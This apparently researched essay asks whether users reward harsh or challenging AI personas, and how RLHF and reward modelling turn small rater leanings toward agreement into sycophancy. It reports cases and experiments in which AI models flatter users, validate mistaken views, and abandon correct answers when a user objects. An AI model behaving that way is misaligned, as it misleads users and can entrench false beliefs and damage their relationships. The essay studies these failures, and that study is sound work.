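# Do users reward harsh and challenging AI personas, and what does that mean for preference learning?

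## What harshness and challenge mean, and how models learn from preferences

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, programs that write text piece by piece. Developers first train them on a very large amount of text, then on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. This later stage, called preference learning, is one reason assistants tend to be polite, encouraging and quick to agree, since people generally rate replies that agree with them somewhat higher.

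Some people nevertheless ask for the opposite. In December 2026 Kumar (2026), in *ChatGPT Roast Trend*, described users asking ChatGPT to "roast" them, or mock them for fun, drawing on their earlier conversations about careers, habits and relationships. L'Italiano's *«Roast senza filtri», le tre parole da scrivere su ChatGPT* (2026) covered the Italian version, a three-word request for a roast without filters. The trend is at least two years old. PetaPixel's *People are Using ChatGPT to Roast Their Instagram Profiles* (2024) described photographers asking the chatbot to be as mean as possible about their pages, and Tech.co's *Why You Should Probably Stop Getting ChatGPT to Roast Your Instagram* put the number of participants at almost 400,000.

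A viral joke is weak evidence of a lasting taste. People join in because their friends have, and someone who enjoys one roast may not want to be mocked while working. Still, Caswell (2026), in *I used ChatGPT's viral roast prompt*, tried it for fun and came away with a different view of her own self-doubt. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that by late 2025 OpenAI was offering "candid" as one of ChatGPT's personality settings. The paper *Antagonistic AI* makes a case for building disagreeable systems on purpose.

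### Manner and content

Harshness is an unkind, blunt, mocking or domineering manner, whatever the reply contains. A reply is challenging when its content questions the user, contradicts her or makes demands of her, in any tone. People who talk about a "brutal" assistant usually conflate the two.

Suppose a novelist pastes in her first chapter and says she thinks it is ready to send to literary agents. It isn't ready, because her heroine, Mara, watches the rain for eighteen pages before a fire breaks out. Here are four replies the novelist might get.

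| Reply | Wording | Harsh? | Challenging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle praise | "What a lovely opening. Mara is so vivid. Send it!" | No | No |
| Gentle criticism | "Mara is promising, but nothing happens until page nineteen. Could the fire come first?" | No | Yes |
| Harsh criticism | "Eighteen pages of a woman looking at rain. No agent will reach the fire. Open with it." | Yes | Yes |
| Insults | "You write like a damp sock." | Yes | Barely |

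Gentle and harsh criticism contain the same advice. The insults match the harsh criticism in tone and imply that the chapter is bad, but they give the novelist no advice she can use. A request to "be harsh with me" is therefore ambiguous. The user may enjoy bluntness, want a laugh, or dislike rudeness but believe that a polite assistant will never tell her about the problem on page nineteen.

Challenge is not always good, either. If the chapter had been good, the harsh criticism would have been wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) grades replies on a seven-step scale that runs from strong challenge, through clarifying questions and neutrality, to explicit validation. It treats agreement with a valid claim as proper and strong challenge to a valid claim as a fault, which it calls "inappropriate pushback".

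Gentle praise for a weak chapter is sycophancy, which means affirming or agreeing with a user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) restricts its formal analysis to agreement with a false belief that the user's message conveys. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also includes excessive or uncritical validation of a user's evaluations and feelings. The novelist's case needs the wider definition, because there is no definitive answer against which to check whether a chapter is ready. An assistant could tell her that agents like 300,000-word debuts, overstate the quality of her work, or encourage her anger at a writing group that had spotted the problem.

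All of these concern content. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes sycophancy as a response whose content agrees with a belief the user has expressed. A kind tone is therefore not sycophantic in itself, and a harsh response can still be sycophantic. In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking an AI tool for feedback on a poem. The tool praised the poem, then agreed that it was trash when Illingworth said so. Similarly, if the novelist, in a bad mood, called her chapter garbage and the assistant agreed, it would be insulting her prose but flattering her judgement.

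Fiction complicates this a little. The novelist might ask the assistant to play Mara's cruel father and write his half of a quarrel. The persona (the consistent character a model presents) is harsh, but its target is Mara, and the novelist chose the story and can stop it. A father who kept apologising would be bad writing. The case changes if she asks for a sneering editor to critique her actual chapter. The editor is still a character, but his remarks about page nineteen are true or false, and useful or useless, just as they would be if the assistant weren't playing a character.

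### Approval, use and benefit

Saying that users "reward" a reply can mean that they rate it well now (approval), come back later (use), or end up better off (benefit). A reply can do well on one measure and badly on another.

If the novelist receives gentle praise, she clicks the thumbs-up and returns the next evening with chapter two, but six months later she has forty rejections. If she receives harsh criticism, she clicks the thumbs-down and stays away for a fortnight, but she moves the fire to page one. If she had asked for a roast, she might give the insult a thumbs-up and send her friends a screenshot, then never ask for another. A different novelist might give up writing after the harsh criticism, so the benefit depends on the person as well as the reply.

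These outcomes are invented, but researchers have measured the same split between ratings and results. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model higher on quality and trust than a non-sycophantic one, and said they were more likely to return to it. Exposure to the sycophantic model also left them less willing to repair a conflict with another person, which their ratings did not reflect. An exploratory analysis suggests one reason is that its replies mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often. Both measures are imperfect, because people who say they would return may not, and some conflicts are not worth repairing.

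OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested candidate versions on a small share of users, who preferred the replies of one known inside the company as HH and were more likely to come back daily when using it. The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days after loud complaints about flattery. Approval in the trial did not even predict approval after release, at least among the users who spoke up.

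Heavier use doesn't prove that people benefit, either. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This is a correlation, and unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more. After withdrawing the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Long-term satisfaction is probably closer to benefit than a thumbs-up is, but it still measures how pleased people are.

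### From votes to a trained assistant

The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes its textbook form. Developers take a model that has already learned to write from a large body of text and tune it on examples of good replies. They then have it produce two replies to the same request and record which one a person prefers, repeating this many times.

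The next step turns the choices into scores. The developers fit a reward model, a second model that reads a request and a reply and gives the reply a number, r, predicting how much people would prefer it. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links the scores to the choices:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If the two replies have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score wouldn't change them.

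Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the formula matches the recorded choices as closely as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the reply the person chose. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 90%, 0.7 for 50%, and 2.3 for 10%. Fitting lowers the total penalty by raising the scores of replies like the chosen ones and lowering the scores of replies like the rejected ones. The finished reward model can then score replies that nobody has compared.

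In the last step, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because otherwise the assistant can learn to produce odd replies that the reward model overrates. In the idealised case, each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(β × r), rescaled so that the total is one. Here r is the reply's score, and β is how strongly training favours high scores.

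Suppose the novelist's four replies have the fitted scores below, and the starting model produces each reply a quarter of the time.

| Reply | Score r | Before training | After weak training (β = 1) | After strong training (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle praise | 1.4 | 25% | 50% | 83% |
| Gentle criticism | 1.0 | 25% | 33% | 17% |
| Harsh criticism | 0 | 25% | 12% | 0.3% |
| Insults | −1.0 | 25% | 5% | under 0.01% |

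With these scores, the formula predicts that only 60% of raters prefer gentle praise to gentle criticism, but after strong training, the assistant writes gentle praise about five times as often as gentle criticism. The formula also predicts that 20% of raters prefer harsh criticism to gentle praise, yet the trained assistant almost never writes harsh criticism.

The scores also separate raters' dislike of a harsh tone from their dislike of criticism, which a single vote combines. Gentle praise scores 1.4 higher than harsh criticism. Tone accounts for 1.0 of that gap, since gentle criticism scores 1.0 higher than harsh criticism that gives the same advice, and content accounts for the other 0.4. A developer who compared only gentle praise with harsh criticism would see raters choose praise four times in five and might conclude that people hate criticism, even though raters mostly disliked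 the tone.

Real training is more complicated than this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things the company tries to reward, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the weight given to each affects the result. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the assistant's own probabilities, but it relies on the same votes. Rawat stresses that pooling votes from people who disagree is already a decision about whose preferences count, and this method doesn't solve that problem.

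### How training can produce sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues explain in two steps how votes lead to flattery. They start with requests in which the user holds a false belief, and pair a reply that agrees with the user with one that corrects the mistake. For each pair, they convert the share of raters who choose agreement into log-odds, which is the score gap that would produce that share under the Bradley–Terry formula. They then average the log-odds across pairs. If the average is above zero, a reward model that fits the votes exactly will on average score agreement above correction. The average can fall below zero even when agreement wins most pairs, because a few pairs in which raters overwhelmingly choose the correction can outweigh many narrow wins for agreement.

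The second step is the amplification in the table above. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant. The same process makes the assistant more truthful when corrections score higher.

The team took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion to each, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The team then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average score, and reduced it on the others.

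It is not fully settled how much raters favour agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) labelled 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features and used the labels to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful replies. In a test close to the novelist's case, they had five assistants of the time comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. The comments were warmer when the user claimed to have written the piece or to like it.

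Bhattacharjee and colleagues later applied their seven-step scale to three collections of human choices. They subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable reply from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers acted as users; 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on an open website; and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreeable replies appeared where agreement was right. But on mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

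Even a weak average lean in preferences can do damage if developers give it too much weight. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Sycophancy has continued since then. According to Illingworth, a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London found that 15 models all abandoned a significant share of their correct climate answers when a user objected, mostly at the first objection.

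Almost all of this evidence concerns agreement. The seven-step scale measures how far a reply sides with the user and doesn't measure rudeness separately, so gentle and harsh criticism of the novelist's chapter could get the same score. A rater who didn't choose a critical reply may have disliked the criticism or only how the assistant phrased it, and we can't tell which from the gaps in these three collections.

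## Why some people want to be criticised

Raters tend to prefer agreeable replies, but psychologists have found since at least the 1980s that some people choose criticism over praise. They have several explanations. A novelist who types "be brutal with me" before pasting in her chapter may think she is a bad writer and want a reader who agrees. She may enjoy mockery, distrust polite readers, or want to fix the book. Or she may have noticed that she learns little from the lessons she enjoys.

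### Confirming a low opinion of oneself

The psychologist William Swann argues that people depend on a stable picture of themselves to predict how others will treat them. According to his self-verification theory, praise that contradicts this picture is unsettling even when it is pleasant. If the theory is right, someone who firmly believes she can't write would prefer a reader who agrees.

To test this, Swann's team asked people with positive and negative self-views whether they would rather meet someone who had evaluated them favourably or unfavourably. Those with negative self-views tended to choose the unfavourable evaluator, and Swann (1997) counted more than a dozen replications in different laboratories. In 1992, Swann and two colleagues also examined what participants said while choosing, and found that people with negative self-views mainly wanted someone whose opinion fitted what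 they already believed about themselves. They rarely mentioned self-improvement, according to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia. A novelist with this motive who asks for criticism wants a low opinion of themselves confirmed more than they want help with the book.

Self-verification, the preference for feedback that matches one's self-view, has a modest effect. *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) pooled 19 studies in which 1,624 people could seek out favourable or unfavourable feedback. The correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, was 0.25 for seeking feedback that matched one's self-view and 0.22 for seeking praise regardless of self-view. The first figure means that praise appeals less to people with low self-views than to others, not that they generally prefer criticism. *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?* (Swann,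 Pelham and Krull, 1989) found that even people with low self-esteem preferred feedback about the traits they liked in themselves. Since roughly 70% of people think well of themselves, self-verification gives most people a reason to want praise.

The result also depended on how researchers asked. When participants had to pick which feedback to read, a match with their self-view mattered more than praise (0.32 against 0.18). When they rated how much they wanted each kind, praise mattered more (0.41 against 0.27), as it did for how they felt about the feedback (0.29 against 0.13). In a 1990 experiment, participants who had to choose quickly picked the favourable evaluator whatever they thought of themselves. So the novelist could think it over and sincerely ask for criticism, then feel bad when she got it and just as sincerely click the thumbs-down.

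Fear of rejection also matters. In one experiment, participants with negative self-views stopped seeking criticism when they were led to expect that the critic would reject them. Kwang and Swann found a similar pattern in couples. When a partner's poor opinion might end the relationship, people were happier with partners who thought highly of them. In more secure marriages, it mattered more that the partner's opinion of them matched their opinion of themselves. Some related evidence is less certain. Kwang and Swann also cite a 2002 paper on how people with low self-esteem react to threats to a relationship, but Campbell (2018) repeated one of its studies and did not find the predicted difference.

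If the theory carries over to AI, people with low self-regard might ask a chatbot for criticism that they would avoid seeking from a new friend, because a chatbot can't leave them. An assistant that gave them this criticism could entrench a painful and false belief.

### Wanting to know what is wrong

The novelist might instead want to find the chapter's faults so she can fix them. Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011) argue in *Tell Me What I Did Wrong* that this wish grows with experience. Beginners are still deciding whether the effort is worthwhile, and praise reassures them. Experienced people have mostly settled that question and want to know how far they still have to go.

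In their first study, 87 American students of French rated two styles of teaching from 1 to 7. One teacher would emphasise what students did well, the other their mistakes and how to fix them. Advanced students gave the correcting teacher 5.45 and the praising teacher 4.25. Beginners had no real preference, rating them 4.92 and 4.96. The Learning Scientists' *Two Myths about Feedback (and Why the Myths are Wrong)* (2016) nevertheless describes the beginners as "overwhelmingly" preferring praise.

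Students who take advanced French may differ from beginners in other ways, so the researchers also tried to create the feeling of expertise. They asked 73 women how often they had manicures, using answer scales that made the same habits look either frequent or rare. All of the women led to feel experienced then chose advice on what to improve over comments on what they did well, and 74% of those led to feel like beginners did the same.

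Another experiment followed 26 students who knew no German as they learned to copy out German texts. They worked for 30 seconds at a time and chose their feedback after each round. After the first round, half asked what they could improve. After the sixth, 82% did, though the share rose and fell in between. In a larger version with 232 people, the researchers chose the feedback. People praised after the first round typed more words correctly in the next round than people who were criticised (19.1 against 17.3). In the last of the 15 rounds, those who had just been criticised did better (16.2 against 14.5). The researchers had written the comments in advance, regardless of what people typed, so the gains probably came from motivation rather than good advice.

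This explanation predicts that a novelist who is committed to her book will want a challenging assistant, though not necessarily a harsh one, especially late in the work, when she is checking the book rather than wondering whether to write it. Finkelstein and Fishbach used "negative feedback" to mean constructive correction, and their definition excluded needlessly hurtful comments. The gentle criticism of Mara's eighteen pages of rain would satisfy this motive as well as the harsh version.

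The finding needs an independent test. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists no replications of it in its online atlas. Of the 38 findings the atlas lists from the *Journal of Consumer Research*, which published the study, 24 failed to replicate, seven had mixed results and seven succeeded. This is a reason for caution, though it isn't the failure rate for the whole journal, because researchers may pick doubtful findings to retest.

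### Enjoying something unpleasant

Some people want to have their writing insulted, which neither motive explains. The psychologist Paul Rozin's idea of benign masochism fits better. People can enjoy an experience that is unpleasant at first, provided they know it is safe.

*Glad to be sad, and other examples of benign masochism* (Rozin, Guillot and colleagues, 2013) studied 29 such activities among students and online workers, and found that many people enjoyed them. The activities fell into groups such as sadness, fear, pain, exhaustion, and burning or bitter tastes. *Notes to Paradox of Tragedy* (Gilmore, 2025) summarises the theory that the experience first sets off positive and negative reactions together, and the person then enjoys the combination from a certain distance. Knowing that the threat isn't real seems to matter. Dogs and pigs in rural Mexico regularly eat leftovers containing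 chilli, but they don't come to prefer it as people there do.

PsyPost's *The paradox of pleasure in pain* covers a later study that treats benign masochism as a trait and links it to a preference for intense, negative experiences. The link isn't surprising, since that preference is close to what the term means, but it does suggest that some people enjoy such experiences more than others.

Applying the theory to chatbot roasts extends it, since Rozin's team wasn't studying chatbots. If this extension is right, people high in the trait will want a harsh assistant when they are playing, and a polite one would spoil the joke. They should stop enjoying the harshness when it no longer feels safe. The novelist may laugh at a line about her fondness for rain but not at one about the divorce she once mentioned to the assistant. Granting her request benefits her by giving her some fun, but it doesn't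 improve the chapter.

### Trusting harsh critics

Harshness can also make a critic seem clever. In "Brilliant but cruel" (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile edited *New York Times* book reviews to make them either favourable or unfavourable. Participants who rated the reviewers' intelligence and competence thought the negative reviewers were smarter, according to Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023). In a companion study, people became more critical when they believed their audience had higher status than they did, which would make sense if they were trying to impress it.

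This predicts that people who want an expert verdict will be drawn to a harsh AI, particularly if they suspect, reasonably, that the usual one flatters everybody. A novelist learns nothing about her chapter from an assistant that praises every chapter, but she learns no more from one that condemns them all. Asking an assistant to be brutal doesn't make it better at spotting a slow opening, and the harsh tone could make bad advice more convincing.

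Amabile's participants were judging someone who had criticised a stranger's book, but Kwang and Swann found that people generally thought favourable feedback about themselves was more accurate (r = 0.31). A novelist might admire a savage review of a rival's novel and decide that the same reviewer had misunderstood hers. We also can't tell from FORRT's atlas how strong Amabile's original effect is, because its *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* page lists no replication of her experiments.

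### Feeling taught and learning

People can also misjudge what teaches them. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared lectures by an experienced, highly rated instructor with classes in which students took an active part, using introductory physics courses at Harvard. The researchers assigned students at random and gave both groups the same content and handouts. Each student took a class of each kind, according to meristem's *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning*. Tests showed that students learned more in the active class, but they thought they had learned more from the lecture.

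In interviews afterwards, some students called the active class "disjointed", according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. They disliked switching between group work and the instructor's feedback. They also worried that nobody would correct their errors, which suggests that some of them wanted more criticism, not less.

The study mainly explains why users might give low ratings to a challenging assistant that helps them, but it also suggests why someone might ask for one. If the novelist knows that she undervalues hard lessons, she can commit to them in advance, much as people hire a trainer they expect to resent. She would want an assistant that made her rewrite the opening herself instead of rewriting it for her. The explanation therefore predicts that people will ask for challenge when they are trying to learn and have previously overestimated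 how much easy lessons taught them, though they may still complain during the lesson.

Hard work and harsh criticism are different, however, and criticism can get in the way of learning. *Learning from failure* (2024) used six preregistered experiments with 1,306 people to test earlier findings that people tune out and learn less when told they got something wrong. The first three experiments reproduced the harm to learning. In *Failure to Learn from Failure Is Mitigated*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with 520 people and fully reproduced the effect only under some conditions. The Rotman School of Management describes research led by Yeun Joon Kim in which negative feedback from supervisors and peers could also stunt creative work.

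### One request, several motives

The novelist could type the same four words for any of these reasons, and her reason affects both what she hopes to get and whether getting it would help her.

| Why she asks for brutality | Reply that would satisfy her | Likely effect of granting it |
|---|---|---|
| She believes she can't write | Agreement that she can't | Her belief hardens and the chapter stays the same |
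| She is committed to the book and wants its faults | Specific corrections, in any tone | The chapter improves, if the faults are real |
| She enjoys mockery | Jokes about the chapter | She has a good time, unless a joke hits something painful |
| She distrusts polite readers | A verdict that sounds independent | She gets useful criticism or a convincing mistake |
| She knows that easy lessons mislead her | Questions and work to do herself | She may learn more while enjoying it less |

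The last column is partly inference, because most of these experiments measured what people chose or felt, not how they fared months later. Motives can also mix or change. The novelist may enjoy the joke about rain and then move the fire to page one. Or she may start out wanting corrections and, after a bad week, want someone to agree that she should give up. A record of her request and her vote wouldn't show that change.

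### From human critics to AI

These findings are mostly about people and human critics. An AI can't end a friendship and has no career as a reviewer to protect, and these differences matter to several of the explanations. Researchers therefore have to test whether the findings carry over to AI.

One set of experiments offers partial evidence, and its results run against self-verification. In *Robust preferences for information that violates one's self-perception*, 58 Israeli psychology students rated their own traits and, about a week later, answered questionnaires that supposedly measured them. The fake scores they received either matched their own ratings or were about 30 points higher or lower. Students could then give up part of a small bonus to retake a questionnaire or to avoid it. On average, they gave up 15.7% of the available money to retake the questionnaires that had rated them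 worse than they rated themselves and 5.8% to retake the ones that had rated them better, but they paid to avoid the ones that agreed with them.

They may only have wanted to correct an unfair score, since they thought the unflattering questionnaires were the least accurate. A later experiment therefore let 50 students choose between seeing their own rating of a trait and a score from a supposedly validated algorithm. All but one usually chose the algorithm, and students chose it about three times in four even when it paid less. But they already knew their own ratings, so they may have been curious about a number they hadn't seen. The algorithm also didn't talk to them or harshly criticise their writing.

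## Experiments comparing agreeable, neutral and challenging assistants

Since 2025, several research teams have tested how people react to an AI that disagrees with them. They vary how much an assistant agrees with its user and randomly assign people to a version. On average, people prefer the version that agrees with them. But when one team let people try three versions and pick a favourite, between a fifth and a quarter picked the one that challenged them.

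### Choosing between three assistants

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice. Each person then had a three-turn conversation with each of three assistants, which were known only as Models A, B and C and ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic assistant agreed with and supported the user's views. The neutral one gave several perspectives without taking a side. Because GPT-4o leans towards flattery, the researchers added a step that removed validating language from the neutral replies. The challenging assistant questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. The researchers produced this behavior by inserting a hidden exchange in which a user asked the model to point out flaws and contradictions in the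 user's reasoning.

All three assistants had the same instructions on tone, so the challenging one wasn't rude. If the novelist had described her quarrel with her writing group, it might have asked whether the group had a point about page nineteen, but it wouldn't have insulted her.

Participants then picked the assistant they would most like to keep talking to, and 273 of them (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. The reported chi-square statistic, which measures how far the votes were from an even three-way split, implies that the other two received 125 and 102 votes, but not which one received more. The challenging assistant therefore got either 25% or 20% of the votes. This difference is small enough to be chance, so people liked the challenging assistant about as much as the neutral one.

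People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to call their choice the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice, which fits the idea that some people distrust a polite reader. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice.

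Some of the votes for the challenging assistant may have come from participants clicking at random. If everyone had done so, it would have received a third of the votes, more than it did. If only one in five had, they would have given it about 33 votes.

Sincere votes don't prove a lasting taste either, because this result has two possible explanations. A fifth of people might always want an assistant that challenges them, or everyone might want one about a fifth of the time, perhaps when they haven't yet made up their minds. Only the first case is preference heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between users. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking the same 500 people again a month later. Taking the lower count, 102 people would choose the challenging assistant both times in the first case, but only about 21 in the second.

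### Three weeks with a challenging assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer study, in which they randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI. Those with an assistant were asked to discuss personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks, for at least seven turns each time. The assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations.

The challenging assistant scored worse than the sycophantic one on most measures participants reported after each conversation. People who used it felt less understood, found the conversation less helpful, felt less good afterwards and were less inclined to act on the advice. They were also less certain of their own views than those who used the sycophantic one. Ratings of helpfulness and mood didn't rise over the three weeks, so there is little sign that people came to value being challenged.

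About 16% of the people with an assistant didn't complete all 12 sessions, and the rate didn't differ significantly between the three assistants. This is weak evidence that people tolerated the challenging assistant, since anyone who finished earned a $10 bonus. The three assistants also had similar effects on people's emotional well-being, even though people felt better right after talking to the sycophantic one.

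The main harms appeared in the comparison between the sycophantic and neutral assistants. People with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also came closer to treating the AI as equal to friends and family as a source of advice. These effects are small, and they weren't concentrated among people who were more agreeable, had weaker social networks or already trusted AI advice. They are a reason to avoid flattery, but they don't show whether being challenged helps people's relationships.

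### Accuracy and approval

The three-way choice does not show whether people like agreement or dislike disagreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) offers some evidence because it includes an ordinary assistant. It tested GPT-5.4-mini without persona instructions, as a baseline, and with three personas. The "objective" persona put accuracy ahead of agreement and kept its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason to reconsider. It was also instructed to stay respectful and not to disagree for the sake of it. The soft sycophantic persona validated users but could gently raise problems, while the hard one agreed even at the expense of the facts.

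The researchers first tested the personas without human participants. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the objective persona's final answer was correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the hard sycophantic persona.

They then assigned 200 people to one persona each for discussions of three policy questions: stronger content moderation, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. The table shows how far the objective persona was ahead of or behind each of the others. Participants rated on a five-point scale, and the rating differences are adjusted estimates.

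| Objective persona compared with | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +22.3 percentage points | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Soft sycophantic | +37.2 percentage points | −0.71 | −0.47 |
| Hard sycophantic | +73.2 percentage points | −0.81 | −0.52 |

Participants also trusted the objective persona about half a point less than the baseline, but their average satisfaction with it was still 3.76 out of 5. The policy questions had no correct answers and accuracy was tested separately, so participants weren't knowingly choosing falsehood over truth.

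The two sycophantic personas, on the other hand, did not score significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. But the baseline was already fairly sycophantic. On one test with two possible answers, it matched the user's opinion 71.7% of the time, while an assistant that ignored that opinion would match it about half the time. Users may reward agreement up to roughly the level that ordinary assistants already provide, and hardly notice any beyond that.

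The low respect scores are harder to interpret. Participants may have found disagreement itself disrespectful, or the objective persona may have sounded colder. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed agreement and conversational style together, so they can't separate these explanations.

Their second study is closer to the novelist's case. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, then revised them after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the personas. People with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with seven for those with the soft sycophantic one. But an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. A short complaint doesn't leave much room for improvement, so a difference might still appear with a novel.

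Disagreement itself did lower trust in another experiment, in which people talked to a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports average trust of 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the participant's view and 4.56 for one that opposed it. Some people praised the opposing chatbot's reasoning and logic, but others found it rigid or inconsistent. The balanced chatbot was the most trusted here, whereas in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues the neutral assistant did much worse than the sycophantic one. The purpose of the conversation may explain the difference, since people preparing for a debate can use arguments from both sides, while people describing a painful quarrel may mainly want to feel understood.

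### Arguing about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with an ordinary GPT-4o, a version that validated their views, or a version that questioned their views and raised other perspectives. A control group talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

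People consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them. Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the disagreeable ones made them less so. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which suggests that users may not recognise a challenging assistant as the more honest one.

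The third experiment tried to separate the effects of one-sided facts from those of validation. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, and others validated or disagreed without giving facts. Attitudes became more extreme and certain mainly because of the one-sided facts, while people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots mainly because of the validation. This suggests that an assistant might keep much of its appeal if it is warm towards the user but gives the evidence on both sides. The researchers didn't test that combination, though, and people might enjoy validation less when it comes with facts they don't like.

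*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), which studied personality as well as opinion, supports the same conclusion. In the experiment, 1,000 people in Britain talked to a GPT-5 assistant for three to five minutes about one of five proposals, such as higher taxes on the rich. The assistant was either extroverted or introverted, and either supportive or critical of the proposal. A critical assistant therefore agreed with any participant who also opposed the proposal.

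Participants were about as satisfied with the critical assistant as with the supportive one (3.54 and 3.43 out of 5). Their ratings were more closely tied to whether the assistant agreed with them. The more strongly they shared its position, the more they trusted it, with correlations of 0.29 for the supportive assistant and 0.24 for the critical one. They also found an assistant that shared their opinion more competent, warmer and more satisfying. Even the larger correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation in trust.

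Matching the assistant's personality to the participant's didn't help. Introverts and extroverts liked the extroverted assistant equally, but introverts were less satisfied with the introverted one than extroverts were. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have found it harder to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. If so, developers can't find the persona someone wants by copying that person's personality.

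Participants also misjudged which assistants had persuaded them. They rated assistants that agreed with them as more persuasive, but their views moved further towards the assistant's position when it disagreed. Some of that movement may be a statistical artefact, because people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and no group answered twice without talking to an assistant. But people who already agree with an assistant also have less reason to move, and a rating of how convincing it sounded doesn't measure that.

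### Telling people they are in the wrong

An assistant's approval or disapproval matters more in personal conflicts, because it is a judgment of what the user did. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that endorsed the user's behaviour with one that disapproved of it. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from Reddit and read a single reply. Reddit readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own.

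The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after the sycophantic replies than after the disapproving ones.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
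| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

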